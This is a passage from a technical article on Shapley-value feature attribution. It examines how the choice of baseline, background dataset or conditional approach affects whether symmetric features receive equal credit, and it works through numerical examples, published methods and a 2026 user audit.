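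3. Set each feature with a negative weight to its (1 − p)-quantile.
4. Start at p = 0 and raise p in small steps until the output is within a chosen tolerance of the threshold.

At p = 0, every feature has the value that minimizes the output, and at p = 1, the value that maximizes it. If the model is continuous and the quantiles change continuously with p, the output passes through every level in between, including the threshold. The quantiles of a yes-or-no feature jump between its two values, so this proof does not cover models with such features.

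In a single-layer model, symmetric features have equal weights, so the procedure sets both to the same quantile, which can be a different number for each feature. In the earlier example of f = x₁ + x₂ with input (10, 10), suppose the first feature is spread evenly between 6 and 10 and the second between −2 and 10. Their means are again 8 and 4. At quantile p, the baseline is (6 + 4p, −2 + 12p) and its output is 4 + 16p. A threshold of 16 requires p = 0.75 and gives the baseline (9, 7), with credits of 1 and 3. A threshold of 12 requires p = 0.5 and gives the mean baseline (8, 4), with credits of 2 and 6.

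The neutral baseline therefore gives symmetric features equal entries only if their quantiles agree at the p where the search stops. Features with the same distribution always meet this condition. In the example, if both features were spread evenly between 6 and 10, a threshold of 16 would give the baseline (8, 8) and credits of 2 each.

Networks with hidden layers need a longer procedure, because their output may not rise steadily with p. The paper treats each node as a single-layer model whose inputs are the nodes before it. The procedure starts from the final output and finds values for the last hidden layer that produce the threshold. Each of these values becomes the target for its own node, and the search continues backwards to the input. The search produces many baselines, and the paper uses all of them by giving each branch of the network its own copy of the features, so an absent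 feature can have several stand-in values at the same time.

Within one copy, even symmetric features with the same distribution can have different entries. Suppose one hidden node uses x₁ − 2·x₂, another uses x₂ − 2·x₁, and the output adds the two. The model is symmetric, but the weights within each node have opposite signs, so the first copy sets x₁ to its p-quantile and x₂ to its (1 − p)-quantile, and the second does the reverse. If the search stops at the same p for both nodes, the copies mirror each other, and features with equal input values still receive equal credit.

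The experiments compared the neutral baseline with zeros, means, random draws from the data and the maximum distance baseline, which is the record farthest from the input. In the running example, if the farthest record were (6, −2), the credits would be 4 and 12.

The first experiment used 100 artificial datasets, each with five independent features drawn from the same normal distribution. The second used records of credit card clients with 23 features. One test removed features and measured the model's confidence as the absolute log-odds of its prediction, which is 0 when the predicted probability is 0.5. Only the neutral baseline made confidence fall steadily to 0 on all the data. Reaching 0 is expected, however, because the procedure chooses this baseline to have an output of 0.5.

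The other test, called ROAR, is more informative. It replaces the features given the most credit with their averages, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs. Random draws did best on the artificial data, followed by zeros and the neutral baseline, while the neutral baseline did best on the credit card data. The paper concludes that the neutral baseline and random draws rank features about equally well. The main practical drawback of the neutral baseline is that the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

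### Learned baseline values

The neutral baseline depends on the decision someone will make with the model. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, instead look for the baseline that makes the model's behaviour simplest to describe. They describe a game as a sum of patterns, where each pattern is a set of features that adds a fixed amount to the output when all of them are present. These amounts are the coefficients on the unanimity games from the uniqueness proof, and the Shapley value splits each amount equally among the features in the pattern.

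Their example, with its constant factor set to 1, is f = (x₁ − 2)·(x₂ − 3) with input (3, 4). With baseline (2, 3), the output is 0 unless both features are present, when it is 1. A single pattern, {1, 2}, describes the game, and each feature receives ½. With baseline (1, 1), the coalition values are v(∅) = 2, v({1}) = −2, v({2}) = −1 and v({1, 2}) = 1. Describing this game takes a constant of 2 and three patterns:

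- {1} adds −4;
- {2} adds −3;
- {1, 2} adds 6.

The credits are −4 + 3 = −1 for feature 1 and −3 + 3 = 0 for feature 2. Ren and colleagues prove that, for products like this one, m incorrect baseline entries can turn one pattern into up to 2ᵐ patterns.

Here the two features get equal credit with the baseline (2, 3), whose entries differ, but not with (1, 1), whose entries are equal. The reason is again the choice of units. If u₁ = x₁ − 2 and u₂ = x₂ − 3, the model becomes the symmetric product u₁·u₂ and the input becomes (1, 1). In these units the baseline (2, 3) is (0, 0), and the baseline (1, 1) is (−1, −2). A good search for simple patterns would find the zero points that reveal the symmetry.

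Counting patterns takes too long when there are many features, so the method instead measures how much each feature adds to small coalitions across a set of inputs. Incorrect baseline entries tend to replace a pattern of many features with patterns of few features, which affect the output even when few features are present. The method therefore starts with a baseline of zeros or means and adjusts it in small steps, by gradient descent, to reduce the absolute size of the features' contributions to small coalitions. In most of the experiments, these coalitions contain up to half of the features for tables and up to a fifth for images.

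This method does not guarantee equal entries for symmetric features either. For f = x₁ + x₂ and a baseline (b₁, b₂), feature i adds xᵢ − bᵢ to every coalition. The method must therefore minimise the sum of

|x₁ − b₁| + |x₂ − b₂|

over the inputs, and the solution is the median of each feature. If the medians are 8 and 4, the learned baseline for the input (10, 10) is (8, 4), and the credits are 2 and 6 once more.

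The result is different for a product such as (x₁ − 3)·(x₂ − 3). If the method penalises only contributions to the empty coalition, feature 1 contributes (x₁ − b₁)·(b₂ − 3) and feature 2 contributes (x₂ − b₂)·(b₁ − 3). When both features vary in the data, all of these contributions are 0 only if b₁ = b₂ = 3, so the symmetric features receive equal baseline entries whatever their medians are. In general, the entries are equal if the method has a unique solution and swapping the two features leaves both the model and the set of inputs unchanged. If there are several solutions, the swap may turn one into another, so the two entries within a solution may differ.

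Ren and colleagues report that starting the search from zeros or from feature means led to similar baselines, except for a few features with several local solutions. They also allow a separate baseline for each input, but a perfect search could then settle on a baseline that gives no credit to any feature. If the baseline equals the input, every contribution is 0 and the penalty reaches its minimum, which is also 0.

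They tested the method on 100 artificial functions whose correct baseline values they could identify as 0 or 1. Of the learned baseline values, 98% to 99% were closer to the correct value than to the other one. In a second test, they calculated credits for functions built from sums, differences and products, counting a credit as correct if the error was at most 0.01. All the credits were correct with the learned baselines, compared with 83% with zero baselines and 73% with mean baselines.

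Both tests define the correct answer by the same preference for simple patterns that guides the method, so they are good evidence that the search works but not that simplicity is the right criterion. Someone who wants to compare an applicant with an average applicant has no reason to accept a different baseline just because it produces fewer patterns.

They also masked parts of images and measured how much of the original patterns survived, together with any new patterns the masks created. Lower ratios are better. On 20 small colour photographs, the ratio was 0.12 for the learned baseline, 0.66 for zeros and 0.80 for means. On 20 images of handwritten digits, it was 0.22 for the learned baseline, 0.30 for means and 1.17 for zeros. The ranking of zeros and means therefore depends on the set of images, even under a criterion designed to compare baselines.

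### Baselines synthesised from the input

Some rules build the baseline from the input itself. One such rule blurs an image, replacing each pixel with an average of its surroundings. Two pixels with the same brightness but different surroundings then have different baseline entries.

Zhuo and Ge (2024) argue that their method, IG², automatically gives two symmetric features equal baseline values if their input values are equal, so equal baseline values are no longer a separate condition for equal credit.

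The method starts at the input and uses a real example from a different class as a reference. It then changes the input step by step so that the network's internal representation moves closer to that of the reference. By default, the representation is the values in the network's second-to-last layer. Each step follows the gradient of the distance between the two representations. The final point is the baseline, and the points along the way form a path for calculating credits, as in integrated gradients.

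The proof is by induction over the steps. The two features start with equal values. If the representation is symmetric in them, the distance has the same derivative with respect to each, so the next step changes both by the same amount and they stay equal. The reference may have unequal entries, because it affects the steps only through its representation.

For f = x₁ + x₂, suppose the representation is the output, the input is (10, 10) and the reference is (8, 4), which has an output of 12. Lowering both features at the same rate until their sum is also 12 gives the baseline (6, 6) and credits of 4 and 4. Using the reference as the baseline would give credits of 2 and 6.

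The claim fails if only the output is symmetric. Suppose the second-to-last layer holds x₁ and x₂ as separate values and the output adds them. Swapping the features leaves the output unchanged but swaps the values in that layer. The distance between two representations is then the ordinary distance between the inputs, so the steps lead straight from (10, 10) to (8, 4). The credits are 2 and 6, even though the model's output is symmetric and the input values are equal.

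Zhuo and Ge extend their definition of symmetry to the representation and note that using the output layer makes the extension unnecessary. But they use the second-to-last layer by default, where separate features can easily remain separate. With that layer, the guarantee covers fewer models than the usual symmetry axiom, which requires only the model's output to be symmetric.

The proof also requires the function to be differentiable where the two features are equal, and the path starts at such a point. The function max(x₁, x₂) is not differentiable there. If the software uses the ReLU formula from the previous section, the first step changes only x₂. With steps of size 1 towards a reference with a lower output, the point moves from (10, 10) to (10, 9), (9, 9) and then (9, 8). Stopping after an odd number of steps leaves the entries unequal.

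The steps must also treat the two features alike. Dividing the whole gradient by its length meets this condition because it scales both features' steps by the same factor. But Zhuo and Ge describe a version of their method that selects only the features with the largest gradients. If the two features tie and the software moves only one of them, their values will no longer be equal. The same can happen if the steps include random noise or use a different step size for each feature.

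These conditions are cases of a more general requirement with two parts. First, the rule must always return a single baseline, and swapping features i and j in the information it uses must swap their baseline entries. Second, the swap must leave that information unchanged. The baseline then stays the same when the entries of i and j are swapped, so the two entries are equal. Feature means meet the first part but fail the second when the two features have different means. A baseline synthesised from the input meets both when the steps that produce it are symmetric in i and j and the reference affects those steps only through a symmetric representation.

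Even then, the credits depend on the units. With the standardised features from the first example, the model is 12 + u₁ + 3·u₂ and the input is (2, 2). The gradient is three times as large for u₂, so u₂ moves three times as fast as u₁. The output reaches 12 at (1.2, −0.4), or (9.2, 2.8) in the original units. The credits are 0.8 and 7.2 instead of 4 and 4, although the model, the input and the reference are the same. The method therefore gives equal entries only in units where the representation is symmetric, and standardising the data can remove the guarantee.

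## Averaging over a background dataset

Many explanation tools use a set of baselines instead of a single one. This set, the background dataset, is often a sample of the training data. To find the value of a coalition, the method fills the absent features with the values from one background record, runs the model, repeats this for every record and averages the outputs. With X′ for a record drawn at random from the background,

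v(S) = the mean of f(input values on S, values from X′ elsewhere).

All the absent features take their values from the same record, so they keep their relationships with each other and lose only their relationship with the features in S.

The Shapley values of this game are the averaged-baseline Shapley credits. Sundararajan and Najmi call the method random-baseline Shapley, and Chen and colleagues call it marginal Shapley. Each coalition value is an average of single-baseline values, so by linearity each input's credit is the average of its baseline Shapley credits with each record used as the baseline, as Merrick and Taly prove.

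### What averaging preserves

The empty coalition is now worth the model's mean output over the background. By efficiency, the credits sum to f(x) minus this mean.

Three of the axioms for models carry over because they hold for every record separately:

- Dummy: a feature that the model ignores receives 0 with every baseline, so its average is 0.
- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of the credits with every baseline, and averaging keeps this relation.
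- Demand monotonicity: if the model never decreases in feature i, raising xᵢ cannot lower the credit of i with any baseline, so it cannot lower the average.

Affine scale invariance also holds if the change of units applies to the background records as well as the input, and anonymity holds if i and j are swapped in every record.

Single baselines also have the property that if one model rises at least as steeply in a feature as another model everywhere, the feature's credit in the steeper model is at least as large in absolute value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that averaging over several baselines can break this property. In their example, a feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, independently of the other feature, and its input value is 2. If the model adds the feature's square root to the output, the feature's credit is √2 minus the average square root, or about 0.032.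 If the model adds the feature itself, the slope is larger throughout this range, but the credit is 0 because the three baselines give credits of 1, 0 and −1, which average to zero.

### When symmetric features receive equal credit

Suppose f is symmetric in features i and j, and both have the value a in the input. Averaging the single-baseline credit gap over the background gives

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [s! (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · [mean of f(a, X′ⱼ, R) − mean of f(a, X′ᵢ, R)].

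R denotes the values of the other features, taken from the input for features in S and from X′ for the rest. The gap is zero if the two means are equal for every S.

In Sundararajan and Najmi's earlier example of x₁ + x₂ with input (2, 2), each feature is independently 1 or 2, with probabilities p and q of a 2. There are four possible baselines:

| Baseline | Probability | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 |
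|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | (1 − p)q | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | p(1 − q) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | pq | 0 | 0 |

Each feature receives a credit of 1 whenever its baseline entry is 1, so the average credits are 1 − p and 1 − q, as given earlier. They sum to 2 − p − q, which is the output (4) minus the mean baseline output (2 + p + q).

When p = q, the baselines (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally likely, so their gaps of 1 and −1 cancel. The averaged credits are therefore equal, even though half of the baselines in the table give unequal credit.

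Sundararajan and Najmi note briefly that, in general, the background distribution must be symmetric in the same features as f, meaning that swapping the entries of i and j in every record leaves the distribution unchanged. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, use the same condition to prove equal credit for a variant that considers only a chosen region of inputs. They say the condition is also needed for averaged-baseline Shapley.

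Symmetry of the background is sufficient for equal credit, but it is also enough for X′ᵢ and X′ⱼ only to have the same joint distribution with the remaining features. The coalition values in which both features are absent cancel in the gap formula, so X′ᵢ and X′ⱼ never appear in the same term, and the relationship between them doesn't matter.

In one example, f = x₁·x₂, the input is (2, 2), and the background consists of the records (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0). The distribution is not symmetric, because swapping the entries gives (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), none of which is in the background. But each feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 once. With the three records as baselines in turn, x₁ receives credits of 3, 2 and 0 and x₂ receives 1, 0 and 4, so both average 5/3.

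No weaker condition guarantees equal credit for every symmetric model and every input. Suppose that, when the remaining features have the values r, feature j equals b in more background rows than feature i does. Suppose also that i and j both equal a in the input, that no remaining feature in the input matches its value in r, and that the model outputs 1 at (a, b, r) and (b, a, r) and 0 everywhere else. Only the empty coalition leaves all the remaining features at r, so the difference in credit between i and j has a single non-zero term, and i receives more credit than j.

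### Equal marginals are not enough

A feature's marginal distribution describes how often each of its values occurs, regardless of the other features. If a model has only two features, equal marginals are enough for equal credit because there are no other features.

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition of low dimensional structures*, derive a formula that shows what happens to the dependence between two features. Their model is x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂. Let m₁ and m₂ be the background means of the two features and c the mean of their product. The credit of feature 1 is

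φ₁ = x₁ − m₁ + x₁·x₂ − c + x₁·m₂ − x₂·m₁,

and exchanging 1 and 2 gives the credit of feature 2. If both input values are a, subtracting one credit from the other leaves (1 + 2a)·(m₂ − m₁). The term c, which depends on how the features vary together, lowers or raises both credits by the same amount and drops out of the gap.

With a third feature, dependence can create a gap. Take f = (x₁ + x₂)·x₃ with input (1, 1, 1). In the background, X′₁ is a fair coin with values 0 and 1, X′₃ always equals X′₁, and X′₂ is an independent fair coin. Features 1 and 2 have the same marginal distribution, and f is symmetric in them. The coalition values are

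- v(∅) = 0.75,
- v({1}) = 0.75, v({2}) = 1 and v({3}) = 1,
- v({1, 2}) = 1, v({1, 3}) = 1.5 and v({2, 3}) = 1.5,
- v({1, 2, 3}) = 2.

The values of {1} and {2} differ because of feature 3. When only feature 1 is present, the model computes (1 + X′₂)·X′₃. Since X′₂ and X′₃ are independent, the mean is 1.5·0.5 = 0.75. When only feature 2 is present, the model computes (X′₁ + 1)·X′₃. X′₁ is 1 exactly when X′₃ is 1, so the product is 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, with a mean of 1.

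The Shapley formula gives credits of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.625, which sum to 1.25, the difference between the output of 2 and the mean output of 0.75. Feature 2 receives 50% more credit than feature 1, although the two have the same role in the model, the same input value and the same marginal distribution, so comparing their histograms would not reveal the problem. A feature's correlations with the rest of the data can therefore affect its credit even though this method never conditions on the features that are present.

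### Drawing each feature separately

One way to remove this effect is to draw each absent feature independently from its own marginal distribution. Merrick and Taly attribute this approach to Quantitative Input Influence (QII). In the three-coin example, features 1 and 2 then each receive 0.375 and feature 3 receives 0.75. Under this approach, equal marginals are enough for symmetric features to receive equal credit, because the draws for the remaining features no longer depend on theirs.

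But the credits now sum to 1.5 instead of 1.25. They sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its mean output, and breaking the link between features 1 and 3 lowers that mean from 0.75 to 0.5.

Sundararajan and Najmi use a simpler example to show that the two approaches are not equivalent. The model is x₁·x₂, the input is (1, 1), and the features are fair coin flips that always match. The background records are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the mean output is 0.5 and each feature receives 0.25. If the features are drawn separately, (0, 1) and (1, 0) also appear, so the mean output falls to 0.25 and each feature receives 0.375. A single baseline at the feature means, (0.5, 0.5), also gives each feature 0.375.

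Drawing each feature separately, as QII does, does not remove the effect of unequal marginals. In the hiring example, where more applicants are male than are good lifters, averaging over real applicants gave credits of 0.05 and 0.45. QII gives 0.075 and 0.475, so the gap is still 0.4.

### Small background samples

Even when the population satisfies the condition for equal credit, a finite sample from it usually does not. Suppose p = q = 0.5 in the example of x₁ + x₂ with input (2, 2), so each feature should receive 0.5. In a sample of 100 records, x₁ might equal 2 in 46 records and x₂ might equal 2 in 53, which gives credits of 0.54 and 0.47. The two counts are equal in about 6% of such samples.

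Chen and colleagues note that the estimated credits are correct on average if the records are independent draws from the background distribution. In this example, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.07 with 100 records and 0.007 with 10,000.

Because each credit is an average over records, Merrick and Taly can calculate a confidence interval for it. With N records, the 95% interval is the average credit plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the single-record credits divided by √N. The same formula applies to the credit gap, which is also an average over records. In the coin example with 100 records, the interval for the gap extends about 0.14 on either side of the estimate, so the observed gap of 0.07 is no evidence that the features differ in the model or the population.

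Sampling error can be much larger for real models. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bicycle rentals and explained a prediction of 210. With 100 background records, the hour of the day received a credit of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The official KernelSHAP software displays a warning when users supply more than 100 records, but 100 were too few to determine the sign of this credit.

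*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends using as many records as possible, perhaps the whole training set. In its experiments on one dataset and one deep-learning model, larger backgrounds gave more stable credits and rankings.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 100-record backgrounds more widely, on four datasets and five types of model. They explained the same predictions five times with different random seeds for the background. The features ranked highest often changed, even for predictions the model made with high confidence. In one example, two runs explained why the same model rejected the same loan applicant. One ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest.

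The background sample was probably not the only cause in that case, because the software evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions that the loan data's 16 features can form. Hwang and colleagues therefore don't attribute all the variation to the background.

For small backgrounds, Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the sample with a few cluster centres, which can make the credits more stable. Hwang and colleagues found that this reduced the variation between runs, but the credits could differ sharply from those for the full training data. A cluster centre is an average of records, so the credits are for a different game. With a single cluster, the background becomes the mean baseline, which gave 0.375 instead of 0.25 for the two coins that always agree.

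To test whether a model f is symmetric in features i and j, one can remove the sampling asymmetry by adding a copy of every background record with the entries of i and j swapped. The enlarged background is symmetric in the two features, so if the input values are equal, any gap between the exact credits must come from the model. In the sample of 100 coin records, both credits become 0.505. If the population itself is not symmetric, however, the enlarged background no longer represents it, and the new credits are measured against a different baseline from the original ones.

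### Matching the background to the question

Merrick and Taly argue that choosing the background is part of defining the question. They propose three steps, called formulate, approximate and explain. The first is to state a contrastive question, like the one about the B+ grade, and use the records it refers to as the background. The second is to estimate the credits using each record as the baseline, and the third is to summarise them with a measure of uncertainty.

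Their case rests partly on the problems that an arbitrary background can cause. Drawing each feature uniformly from its range closed the gap in the hiring example, and it always gives equal credit to symmetric features with the same range. But Merrick and Taly also tried uniform draws on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The person they examined had no capital gains, like more than 90% of people in the data. Uniform draws almost never produce a capital gain of exactly zero, so nearly every comparison was with someone who had one, and capital gains received a credit of −0.79. With the real data as background, the credit was −0.03.

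Averaging over the real data can also hide important patterns. Merrick and Taly grouped the background records into five clusters, so that records in the same cluster produced similar credits. The largest cluster, with 55% of the records, contained people similar to the person in question, and every credit was close to zero. Capital gains received −0.70 in a cluster with 4% of the records, and education received −0.47 in another with 2%. Both effects nearly disappeared in the average over all the records.

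Positive and negative credits can also cancel, as in the square-root example. For the bicycle prediction, the hour of the day had an average credit of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest absolute credit of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single record. Its average credit within each of five clusters ranged from −247 to 140. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend checking the spread of the credits before relying on their mean.

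In the loan example, restricting the comparison to accepted applications changed the total credit as well as how it was divided among the inputs. The mean predicted risk was 0.14 among all applications and 0.05 among accepted ones, so the total was larger in the narrower comparison. The number of recently opened accounts received the most credit in both comparisons, 0.10 against all applications and 0.11 against accepted ones.

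Selecting background records by their output can affect equal credit. If f and the background are both symmetric in i and j, each record has the same output as its mirror image, so the selected records are symmetric too. Features i and j then still receive equal credit when their input values are equal. The weaker condition on joint distributions does not guarantee this. In the earlier background of (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0), the product x₁·x₂ is positive only for (1, 2). Selecting the records with positive outputs leaves that one baseline, and the credits change from 5/3 each to 2 and 0.

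Merrick and Taly make a good case that the background should match the question, but someone still has to choose the question. A lender could choose a comparison group that gives little credit to a feature it doesn't want to discuss. If the lender reported the group along with the credits, readers could at least notice that choice.

### The 2026 audit of Shapley explanations

In their audit, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of stand-in values matters to the people who use the explanations. The cases came from datasets about health, credit, income and fraud, and the sampling-based explanations used backgrounds of 100 records.

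The participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest credits, and short sentences based on the credits. They judged whether each case was a risk and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity. Only the kind of explanation varied, and some cases had no explanation.

The table gives odds ratios adjusted for differences such as case difficulty and participant experience. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than average.

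| Source of stand-in values | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Feature means | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform draws | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Background records | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Records similar to the input on the present features | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Generated cases with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
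| Records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically reliable. Participants found explanations clearest when the method drew each feature separately. But the standard errors for clarity were 0.19 for separate draws and 0.14 for whole background records, so the difference between the two may be due to chance. Feature means, similar records and generated cases raised confidence most.

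Automatic measures of quality did not predict these ratings. Drawing features separately and drawing whole records scored the same on the two tests that remove or restore features in order of credit. Using only records with outputs in a chosen range scored best on restoring features and concentrated the credit on the fewest features, but participants found those explanations confusing.

For speed, the audit used neural networks to estimate the credits. Their top-ranked feature matched that of a slower reference calculation about 80% of the time for background records, but only 53% for generated cases. Some of the differences between kinds of stand-in values may therefore come from the estimates and not from the values themselves. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider the estimates accurate enough to rule this out, which seems optimistic for the generated cases.

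Selecting records by their output is close to what Merrick and Taly recommend, so its low clarity rating is some evidence against their proposal. However, the participants were judging risk, not asking why a case differed from a particular group, and the interface, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe it, did not name the comparison group. A fairer test would show the contrastive question beside the credits.

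## Conditioning on the features that are present

Averaging over a background dataset can combine values that never occur together in real data. In census data it can produce a "husband" who has never married, an example from Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. Conditional Shapley avoids such combinations by using only records that match the input on the features that are present. With X for a record drawn at random from the data,

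v(S) = the mean of f(X) over the records that have the input's values on S.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe the calculation as a procedure that starts with all the records and goes through the features in some order. For each feature, it deletes the records whose value for that feature differs from the input's, and credits the feature with the resulting change in the mean output. It then averages each feature's credits over all orders.

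The empty coalition matches every record, so the credits have the same total as under averaged-baseline Shapley.

### Independent features

If the features are independent, conditional and averaged-baseline Shapley give the same credits. For any coalition S, the features outside S have the same distribution in the records that match the input on S as in the whole dataset. The mean output over the matching records is therefore the mean of f(input values on S, values from X elsewhere) over all records, which is the value of S under averaged-baseline Shapley.

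The features were independent in the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ with input (2, 2), so conditional Shapley values give the same unequal credits, 1 − p and 1 − q.

Baseline Shapley is a limiting case of conditional Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi let each feature independently take its input value with a small probability ε and its baseline value otherwise, so that absent features are almost always at the baseline. For x₁·x₂ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the empty coalition is worth ε², each feature alone is worth ε, and both together are worth 1. Each feature therefore receives a credit of (1 − ε²)/2, which approaches ½ as ε approaches 0.

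### When symmetric features receive equal credit

Suppose f is symmetric in features i and j, and both have the value a in the input. The two features receive equal credit if swapping entries i and j in every record leaves the data distribution unchanged.

To prove this, let S be a coalition that contains neither feature. Then v(S ∪ {i}) is the mean output over the records that match the input on S and have a in entry i. Swapping entries i and j turns these into the records that match the input on S and have a in entry j, whose mean output is v(S ∪ {j}). The swap preserves the frequencies because the distribution is symmetric, and it preserves the outputs because f is symmetric. Therefore v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}).

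With only two features, equal marginal distributions are enough under averaged-baseline Shapley, but not under conditional Shapley. For f = x₁·x₂, take the input (2, 2) and the records (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2). Each feature takes the values 0 and 1 once and the value 2 twice, so averaged-baseline Shapley gives each a credit of 1.25. Under conditional Shapley, the coalition values are

- v(∅) = 1.5, the mean output over all four records,
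- v({1}) = 2, the mean output for (2, 0) and (2, 2),
- v({2}) = 3, the mean output for (1, 2) and (2, 2),
- v({1, 2}) = 4.

The credits are 0.75 and 1.75. The relationship between the two features matters here because the value of one carries information about the other.

### Equal credit for a copied feature

Conditional Shapley can also give equal credit to features that the model treats differently. Let f = x₁, and suppose that feature 1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability and feature 2 is a copy of it. With input (1, 1), the empty coalition is worth ½. Knowing either feature reveals that x₁ = 1, so {1}, {2} and {1, 2} are all worth 1. In each order, the first feature adds ½ and the second adds 0, so each receives ¼ on average. Under averaged-baseline Shapley, {2} is worth only ½, because setting feature 2 to 1 doesn't affect feature 1, so feature 1 receives ½ and feature 2 receives 0.

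The unused feature receives credit even if it is an inexact copy. If the two coins agree 90% of the time, {2} has value 0.9, and the conditional credits are 0.3 for the used coin and 0.2 for the unused one. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, prove that an unused feature receives zero credit under conditional Shapley if it is independent of the others.

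When one input is an exact copy of the other, the model cannot be identified from its conditional credits. The models x₁, x₂, x₁·x₂ and 2·x₁ − x₂ all output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), the only records that occur, so conditional Shapley gives each input ¼ under all four models. Averaged-baseline Shapley gives the two inputs ½ and 0 for x₁, 0 and ½ for x₂, ¼ and ¼ for x₁·x₂, and 1 and −½ for 2·x₁ − x₂.

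A similar pattern appeared when Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Averaged-baseline Shapley gave marital status more credit than relationship, a feature with values such as "husband". Conditional Shapley gave the two features equal credit because they are so closely correlated. These credits are averages over many predictions, so they describe the model's general behaviour.

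### Input values that occur only once

Conditional Shapley is difficult to calculate from a finite dataset because few records may match the input. In the extreme case, the input is one of the records and each of its values occurs in no other record. Every non-empty coalition then matches only the input itself, so its value is f(x). Whichever feature comes first in an order receives the whole difference between f(x) and the mean output, and the rest receive 0. Each of the n features comes first equally often, so each receives

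(f(x) − mean output) / n,

whatever the model is. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would be enough to make all the credits identical.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with f = 10·x₁ − 10·x₂ and an unused third feature. The features are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input is (3, −3, 10). Because the features are independent, the correct conditional credits equal the averaged-baseline credits of 30, 30 and 0. Exact matching gives each feature 20. This error comes from estimation, whereas the copied feature would still receive credit with unlimited data.

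One remedy is to include records that are close to the input rather than identical to it. Sundararajan and Najmi tried two definitions of "close", 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and found that the choice changed the credits. In the example from Yeh and colleagues, a smoothed estimate based on about 1,000 records still gave the unused feature more credit than the other two features received on average. Its credit came close to 0 only with more than 10,000 records.

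As another remedy, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, train a second network to predict the model's output from the features that are present. But Yeh and colleagues prove that the network with the smallest possible training error would reproduce the exact-match values, including their flaw. Limiting how closely the network can fit the data may prevent this. In Yeh and colleagues' example, the learned values still gave the unused feature too much credit with 100,000 records.

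### Dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity

Sundararajan and Najmi note that conditional Shapley satisfies affine scale invariance, but they use small datasets to argue that it violates the dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity axioms for models.

For the first two, a record is (5, 5) with a tiny probability and otherwise (1, 1) or (1, 2) with equal probability. The input is (5, 5), and no other record shares either of its values. For the model x₂², the output is 25 and the mean is about 2.5, so each feature receives about 11.25. Feature 1 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, which violates the dummy axiom.

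To test linearity, they add the model x₁ to the model x₂². They give feature 2 a credit of 22.5 in the model x₂², the full difference between the output of 25 and the mean of 2.5, and a credit of 0 in the model x₁. For the sum of the two models, the output is 30 and the mean is about 3.5, so each feature receives half the difference, or 13.25. Linearity would require feature 2 to receive 22.5, so they conclude that it fails.

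But this comparison changes the set of players. The figures of 22.5 and 0 come from treating each part as a model with a single feature, while 13.25 comes from a game with two. With both features as players throughout, the credits add up:

| Model | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂² | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂² | 13.25 | 13.25 |

Conditional Shapley satisfies linearity as long as the features and the data stay the same. For any two models, the mean of their summed outputs over the matching records equals the sum of their separate means. The coalition values therefore add, and the Shapley formula preserves this addition in the attributions.

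Conditional Shapley does have a practical limitation, which is that removing an unused feature from the game can change the other credits. In the copied-feature example, removing the unused copy raises the credit of feature 1 from ¼ to ½. Under averaged-baseline Shapley, the other credits stay the same. Filom and colleagues use this to explain each tree in an ensemble with only the features on which it splits, which greatly reduces the number of coalitions. Conditional Shapley does not allow this shortcut. Removing unused features may also explain the large failures of linearity that Sundararajan and Najmi report for an ensemble of two small trees.

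Their example of a demand monotonicity violation is sound. The model is 100·x₁ + x₂, and the records (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Feature 2 receives about 16.1 for the input (1, 0) and about −7.9 for (1, 1), so raising x₂ lowers its credit even though it raises the model's output. This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs only in a record where x₁ = 1, so it indicates a high output. Under averaged-baseline Shapley, the credit for feature 2 rises from −0.67 to 0.33 for the same inputs.

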